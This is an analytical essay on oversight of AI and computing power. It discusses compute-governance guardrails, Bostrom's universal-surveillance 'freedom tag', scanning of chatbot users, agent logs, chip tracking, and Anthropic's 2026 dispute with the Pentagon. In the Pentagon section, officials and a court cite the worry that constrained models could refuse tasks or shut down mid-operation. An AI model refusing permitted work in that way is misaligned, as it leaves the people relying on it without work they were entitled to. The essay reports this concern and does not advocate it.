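Researchers anticipated many of these problems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that governments could use chips to oversee AI because chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and disagreed about which measures were desirable.

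They warned that oversight could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. It could also fail, because algorithms improve, some dangerous models need little computing power, and strict controls give people a reason to evade them. They proposed five guardrails:

- leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone;
- use methods that protect privacy;
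- restrict computing power in advance only where the risk justifies acting before any harm occurs;
- review the list of controlled technologies regularly;
- build in legal and procedural safeguards.

Heim and colleagues gave examples of the last of these, including limits on what regulators can ask for, protection for whistleblowers and review by judges. They thought that advance controls suited catastrophic harms, which nobody could compensate for afterwards, and that ordinary penalties would be enough for most misuse.

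Governments have adopted only some of the measures in the 2024 paper. EU law requires developers to report. The paper also suggested an international register of chips. No such register exists, although Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act would serve part of the same purpose for some exports. No government is known to require the more ambitious measures, such as hardware that limits how many chips can work together or a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run.

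The first guardrail has fared best. The EU's threshold and the American test of "significant" computing power both leave out small users. But neither limit is permanent, and revising a threshold is much easier than building a new monitoring system.

### Bostrom's "freedom tag"

One much older proposal would monitor everyone on Earth. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a "freedom tag" that each person would wear around the neck. Bostrom presents it as a successor to existing devices, including the ankle tag that several countries use as an alternative to prison.

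The tag would carry cameras and microphones and send encrypted video and sound to AI software. If the software detected suspicious activity, an officer would watch the feed and could speak to the wearer, send a drone or dispatch the police. People could take the tag off only in places that had enough other sensors. The system would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation needed them. Software and people would monitor the officers for abuse.

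Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The case for the tag then runs as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it may eventually let individuals or small groups cause destruction on a huge scale.
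2. Governments may be unable to keep the method secret or remove the ingredients from circulation.
3. Among billions of people, a few would use it even at the cost of their own lives, so the threat of punishment would not stop all of them.
4. Governments would therefore have to intercept every attempt in advance, which means watching everyone closely.
5. The warning might come only days or hours ahead, so the system would have to exist already.

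Bostrom does not say that governments should build it. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks nobody should feel confident that none does. His argument gives a reason for stronger surveillance, but the weight of that reason depends on how likely a black ball is, and he leaves open whether the reasons against surveillance outweigh it. The argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

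A government could also build the system and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to turn it on. Designing the system to work only with permission from several independent bodies would partly reduce that risk.

### Objections to the freedom tag

The most serious objection is that the tag could itself cause a catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that states have caused the disasters closest in scale to those Bostrom fears, often within their own borders. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government with total surveillance would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a reason to crush dissent.

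Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots, but replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He adds that even if surveillance raised the overall risk of tyranny, the increase might be worth accepting to avoid destruction. Nobody can reliably estimate either risk. But a tyranny that used the tag would be unusually hard to end, because the device that detects a bomb-maker would also detect people planning a protest.

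Critics sometimes overstate Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance. A reader's comment under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that he calls it necessary in a specific case, where one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. The objection about tyranny still applies in that case, but the surveillance would be meant to prevent something far worse than ordinary crime.

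Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people. The effect's namesake is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A novel is weak evidence for how many people would react this way, but if one person can destroy a city, even a rare reaction matters. Ćirković suggests adding to Bostrom's measures by mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones early.

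Other critics doubt that the world is becoming so fragile, or that surveillance is the best protection. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical of the claimed trend and warns against relying too much on governance. The forum essay argues that many dangers have technical remedies, such as better vaccines and protective equipment against an engineered disease, which faster progress might deliver in time. Bostrom would reply that a remedy may arrive too late, or not exist.

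Universal monitoring would depend on software far more accurate than today's tags. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Tagging in England and Wales costs more than 40 times that per person, partly because people have to deal with the alerts. At Germany's rate of about 170 alerts a year for each wearer, eight billion people would generate about 3.7 billion alerts a day. If each took ten minutes, governments would need nearly 80 million officers on duty every day. Software that raised one false alarm per person every ten years would reduce the number of officers to about 46,000.

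Bostrom also thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. That saving would give governments a motive to use it for much more than preventing mass destruction. He also describes how near-total surveillance could arrive without any crisis, as collecting data gradually became easier. This would be close to function creep on a very large scale.

### Why most AI oversight needs nothing like it

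Most proposals for overseeing AI neither require anyone to wear a device nor let officials watch people's daily lives. The freedom tag is a response to dangers that anyone could create at home from common materials. Training the most powerful AI models, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so a regulator can learn a lot by dealing with a few companies.

That difference could shrink. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can copy the model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. If a freely available model could help one person kill millions, reports on training runs would come too late, and governments would face more pressure to watch users. Governments could still start with the materials an attacker would need, as Bostrom recommends for biology. For example, laboratories that make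 DNA to order can check their customers without monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

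## Is AI monitoring likely to follow the same path, and which safeguards fit it?

AI monitoring will probably spread in some of the ways that tagging did, but the likelihood differs for scanning users, overseeing models and tracking chips. Companies that scan conversations face most of the pressures that led officials to tag more people. The pressures to expand chip tracking are weaker, and tracking chips reveals little about anyone. The spread of model oversight is harder to predict, because an agent's log is often also a record of the people who work alongside it.

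### The drivers compared

The table compares the strength of each driver with its strength in tagging. It leaves out prison crowding, which has no counterpart in AI.

| Driver | Scanning of users | Oversight of models | Tracking of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost of adding one more | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger, but adds machines |
| Blame for missed cases | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| Payment per device | Absent | Absent | Absent |
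| Pressured consent | Weaker | Stronger for bystanders | Weaker, and falls on companies |
| Missing counts | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker |

Tagging someone in England and Wales costs about £4,900 a year. Scanning one more chatbot user costs a company almost nothing, because the software already runs on everyone's conversations. Searching agents' logs also costs little once the logs exist. Human review of flagged conversations is the expensive part. In the earlier example with one billion users, the company needed about 100 reviewers, so it had a reason to keep the scanner from flagging too much. If software took over the reviewers' work, that reason would disappear.

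A company that scans conversations is more exposed to blame than a probation officer, because it may hold what a killer wrote before an attack. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI justified not reporting the Tumbler Ridge user by saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police turned up unannounced. But bereaved families can sue over a missed threat, whereas a harmless person may never learn why the police visited.

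When an AI agent does damage, people blame its developer, which gives the developer a reason to record more of what agents do. Chip smuggling embarrasses officials, but it rarely has a victim the press can name.

Nobody pays OpenAI or Anthropic per user scanned, and Nvidia gives its location software away. But government agencies will pay for AI that can analyse data about people, and a supplier that refuses to allow that use can lose the contract.

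Someone offered an electronic tag instead of prison will agree to almost anything, but a chatbot user who dislikes the terms can stop using the service. An employee whose manager requires them to use an AI agent has less choice, and colleagues whose emails end up in the agent's log have none, because nobody asks them. With chip tracking, cloud companies are under pressure to agree because they need Nvidia's products.

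AI companies publish less about police referrals than the British government publishes about tags. Even less is known about AI agents' logs, because each company keeps its own. Chips are easier to count, and Nvidia has said how many chips its software covers.

### Cheaper reading

Many records about people have stayed private in practice because nobody had time to read them. Privacy researchers call this practical obscurity. In the English scheme that matches tags with crimes, probation staff spent roughly 33 hours per completed order reviewing location records, which limited how many people they could follow closely. According to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them. ICE agents search the database of these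 reports about a million times a year.

AI makes it much cheaper to read through what people have written. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real names the researchers already knew. They gave the agent summaries of each user's posts with names and links removed. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

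The 338 users had openly linked to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. The agent relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, so its advantage was its lower cost. At those prices, trying to find a million people would cost between $1 million and $4 million. At two hours per person, the same work would take about 1,200 human investigators a year.

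Chat records and agents' logs are text too, so they should also become cheaper to read. A company that has stored a year of conversations could search all of them for a new purpose without collecting more data. Monitoring could therefore intensify without the company hiring anyone to read the records.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over this kind of reading. The dispute was about using AI to watch people, rather than monitoring AI. But the records at issue reportedly included people's questions to chatbots, so the dispute is relevant to what could happen to the data AI companies hold.

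American agencies buy location and browsing data from brokers, who collect it from advertising markets and other commercial tracking. Bang and Gallagher explain in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that agencies treat this data as publicly available and therefore analyse it without a warrant.

In January 2026, when Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, the department asked to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but wrote that mass domestic surveillance, if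 legal, was legal only because the law had not kept up with AI.

The Pentagon replied that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, offered to acknowledge the existing surveillance laws in writing but said a private company could not set the military's rules. Michael also told Fortune (2026) that a guardrail might make the software refuse a task during an operation and leave troops in danger.

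The two sides were further apart than these statements suggest. The law allows the government to buy Americans' data and analyse it with AI, so a promise to obey the law does not prevent this. The talks broke down over this point, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in The New York Times and The Atlantic. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law. In return, it wanted a binding guarantee that the Pentagon would not use Claude on commercial data about Americans, and the Pentagon refused.

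On 27 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The first version restricted the monitoring of "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this wording would have left out location and browsing data. Three days later the two sides added a ban on "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including tracking that uses purchased data.

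OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the NSA could use the company's models only under a new agreement, and that OpenAI runs its own software to detect forbidden uses. EFF and Tech Policy Press object to the word "deliberate" because agencies often collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws, with opposite results so far. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one version as "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. The Pentagon may still choose to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

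On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other version of the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

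On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

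Neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed Anthropic's win but noted that people's privacy still depends on companies because Congress has not passed its own safeguards. A limit in one supplier's contract protects people only while the government uses that supplier, and the Pentagon found another supplier within hours.

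### Objections to the comparison

Courts and immigration officers impose tags, whereas a chatbot user can change provider or download an open model and run it on their own computer. A company that reports too many people could therefore lose customers, a risk that no tagging agency runs. But customers can't compare companies that don't publish how often they report people, and changing provider doesn't help someone whose messages appear in another person's agent log.

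People with the most to hide have the most reason to leave AI services that companies scan. If many do, governments may decide that this scanning doesn't work and look for controls that are harder to avoid, such as identity checks on anyone who rents computing power.

Another objection is that monitoring a machine is different from monitoring a person. This is largely right for chips and training runs, which have no liberty to lose and whose records rarely identify users. For agents, whether the objection holds depends on whether the logs include people's messages.

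Automated review may also expose less than human review. If software checks a million conversations and passes on only a handful, staff read only that handful. Germany's constitutional court relied on a similar distinction when it upheld GPS tagging. In a personal post on Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI employee argues that AI can expand oversight as well as surveillance.

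The same post explains why automation could be dangerous. Authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient staffs to spy on their citizens, and in East Germany about 1% of the population served as informants. An AI system might never refuse an order or leak it, as some of those people might. Automated review therefore protects privacy only if strict rules govern who chooses what it looks for and what happens after it flags something.

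Too little monitoring also leads to deaths. Safeguards cannot remove this problem, because any rule that prevents some needless reports will also block some useful ones. But OpenAI already had a warning about the Tumbler Ridge killer, so that case supports improving how companies handle the warnings they have more than it supports collecting more data.

### Limits on who can be monitored

Defining in statute what can be monitored suits chips and training runs, because a legislature can exclude small users by size. The EU does this, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, recommends it. However, a small but dangerous model, such as one specialised in biology, could escape notice.

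A statute on scanning would have to define which conversations a company may pass to the police, for example those that name a victim and a weapon. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants regulation, not a company alone, to set the conditions for such decisions. Canada's Bill C-34 would leave them to a regulator's guidelines. A statutory test would stop companies from loosening their criteria on their own, but one as strict as OpenAI's old test would miss cases like Tumbler Ridge.

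A statute could require logs of AI agents' work only when that work might cause serious harm, such as moving money or changing medical records. Investigators would then have less evidence if an apparently routine task went wrong.

Sweden's rule that a tag may only replace a prison sentence is hard to apply to scanning, because most users would otherwise face no control. A company could still apply the rule to bans, by letting someone it had decided to ban keep a closely monitored account instead. It would have to record the decision to ban first. Otherwise, it could impose monitored accounts on people it would never have banned. The drawback is that a dangerous user would keep access to the model.

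Replacement fits chips better, because a government could approve exports of tracked chips to buyers it would otherwise refuse. The Chip Security Act would instead impose checks on advanced chips shipped abroad, including chips that could otherwise be exported without them. Replacement also has a risk, since tracking can show that someone has diverted a chip but can't bring it back.

It is practical to have a judge approve each police referral, but not each raw flag. In the earlier example, the strict test produced about 10,800 referrals. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,700 hours, which is less than two judges work in a year. Reviewing the million flags at the same rate would take about 150 judges a year. In an emergency, someone could die during even a short delay, so a judge might have to review the referral after it is sent to the police.

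Investigators usually have time to get a warrant for stored chats and agents' logs. A warrant rule for purchased data would have settled much of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it would also stop agencies from searching everyone's records for unknown suspects. Heim and colleagues also propose judicial review of controls on computing power, which would let a cloud company challenge a demand for its customers' data.

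### Limits on the data

OpenAI's Pentagon contract is an attempt at purpose limitation. It refers to surveillance laws as they stood when the parties signed it, which OpenAI says will keep the limits in place even if the law changes. But the parties can rewrite it without public debate, and outsiders can't check how the military uses a model on classified networks. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract.

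Senator Ron Wyden has asked Anthropic and three rivals whether they forbid government customers to analyse location and browsing data, according to Bang and Gallagher. Even if all four do, any of them could later lift the ban. A law like the one that protects Germany's toll data would bind the agencies themselves, whichever supplier they used.

A law that limits which data officials may search can slow an investigation, as it did in the case of Germany's motorway gunman. But the fear that a model might refuse a task in the middle of a battle concerns limits built into the software, and such a law would not require the model to refuse anything.

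Under purpose limitation, companies that scan their users could use what they find to prevent violence, for example, but not to report suspected fraud, so some fraud would go unreported. Employers could keep AI agents' logs to investigate failures but not use them to rate staff, with little loss of safety.

Deletion dates involve a harder trade-off. Staff who handle Germany's new domestic violence tags will normally have to delete location data within two months. Under the same limit, OpenAI would have had to delete the June 2025 conversations by the end of August, months before the Tumbler Ridge killings, and nobody could have reviewed the case again under looser criteria. A company could reduce this problem by keeping flagged conversations longer and quickly deleting the scanner's results for everyone else.

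Operators may also need to keep agents' logs for many months, because damage can be discovered late. A chip's old location readings are less useful once a newer check has confirmed where it is, although they can help investigators trace a smuggling route. Deleting data can destroy the evidence of whether a system worked, as it did with Singapore's contact-tracing app, so operators should publish their results before deleting the data.

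### Counts and end dates

Publishing counts reduces safety the least, because a would-be attacker can't use a total to work out how to avoid the scanner. Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies tell a regulator how often they notify the police, and Heim and colleagues suggest public reports from bodies that oversee computing power. A useful report on referrals would also include how many led to police action and how many concerned someone harmless. Companies can't supply those figures unless the police report back to them.

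Counts give voters and courts information to act on, and they would let researchers check forecasts about AI monitoring. They don't stop growth by themselves, as the UK's DNA database shows. As a complementary step, the OpenAI employee's post proposes that AI companies track the risk of mass surveillance as they track the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

An end date suits chip rules particularly well, because any list of advanced chips soon goes out of date. Heim and colleagues propose built-in reviews, which are weaker because a control stays in force unless officials act to change it. A legal duty to report users to the police could also lapse after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed it. A useful programme might end because politicians were deadlocked over something else, but a short automatic extension would reduce that risk. An end date in a company's own policy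 would achieve less, because the company could renew the policy without asking anyone.

### What to expect

Scanning users' conversations is the form of AI monitoring most likely to spread. If companies continue to set their own criteria for referring people to the police, publish no counts of those referrals, and face lawsuits mainly over the threats they miss, they will probably refer more people, and for vaguer threats. In the United States, scanning is less likely to spread to crimes that endanger nobody, because the law restricts what companies may voluntarily disclose about their customers' conversations. Fixed criteria, published counts and review by a judge would make both kinds of spread less likely.

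Monitoring of models will probably intensify, since developers have good reasons to record more of what agents do. Some employers will use the logs to judge their staff if they can search them by name, but this is much less likely if only safety investigators can search them.

Chip tracking will probably cover many more chips soon if Congress passes the Chip Security Act or Nvidia carries out its plan. It is unlikely to be used to watch individuals unless a government makes cloud companies link chips to user accounts or extends the rules to ordinary computers.

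These signs would help to test the forecasts by the end of 2028:

| Kind of monitoring | Signs that the forecast is right | Signs that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning of users | Referrals per million users rise, or a company loosens its criteria again | Published referral rates stay flat without new legal limits |
| Oversight of models | Logs become more detailed, and agents' logs appear in disciplinary cases where employers can search them | Developers record less, or employers with full access leave the logs alone |
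| Tracking of chips | More exported chips report their location, with no link to individual users | Tracking stalls despite the new rules, or regulators ask cloud companies to name the people using each chip |

Referrals to police have to be measured against the number of users, because a chatbot that gains users will produce more referrals even if its criteria stay the same. If companies refer a growing share of their users and police find a shrinking share of those referrals worth acting on, the companies are probably reporting people they would once have left alone.
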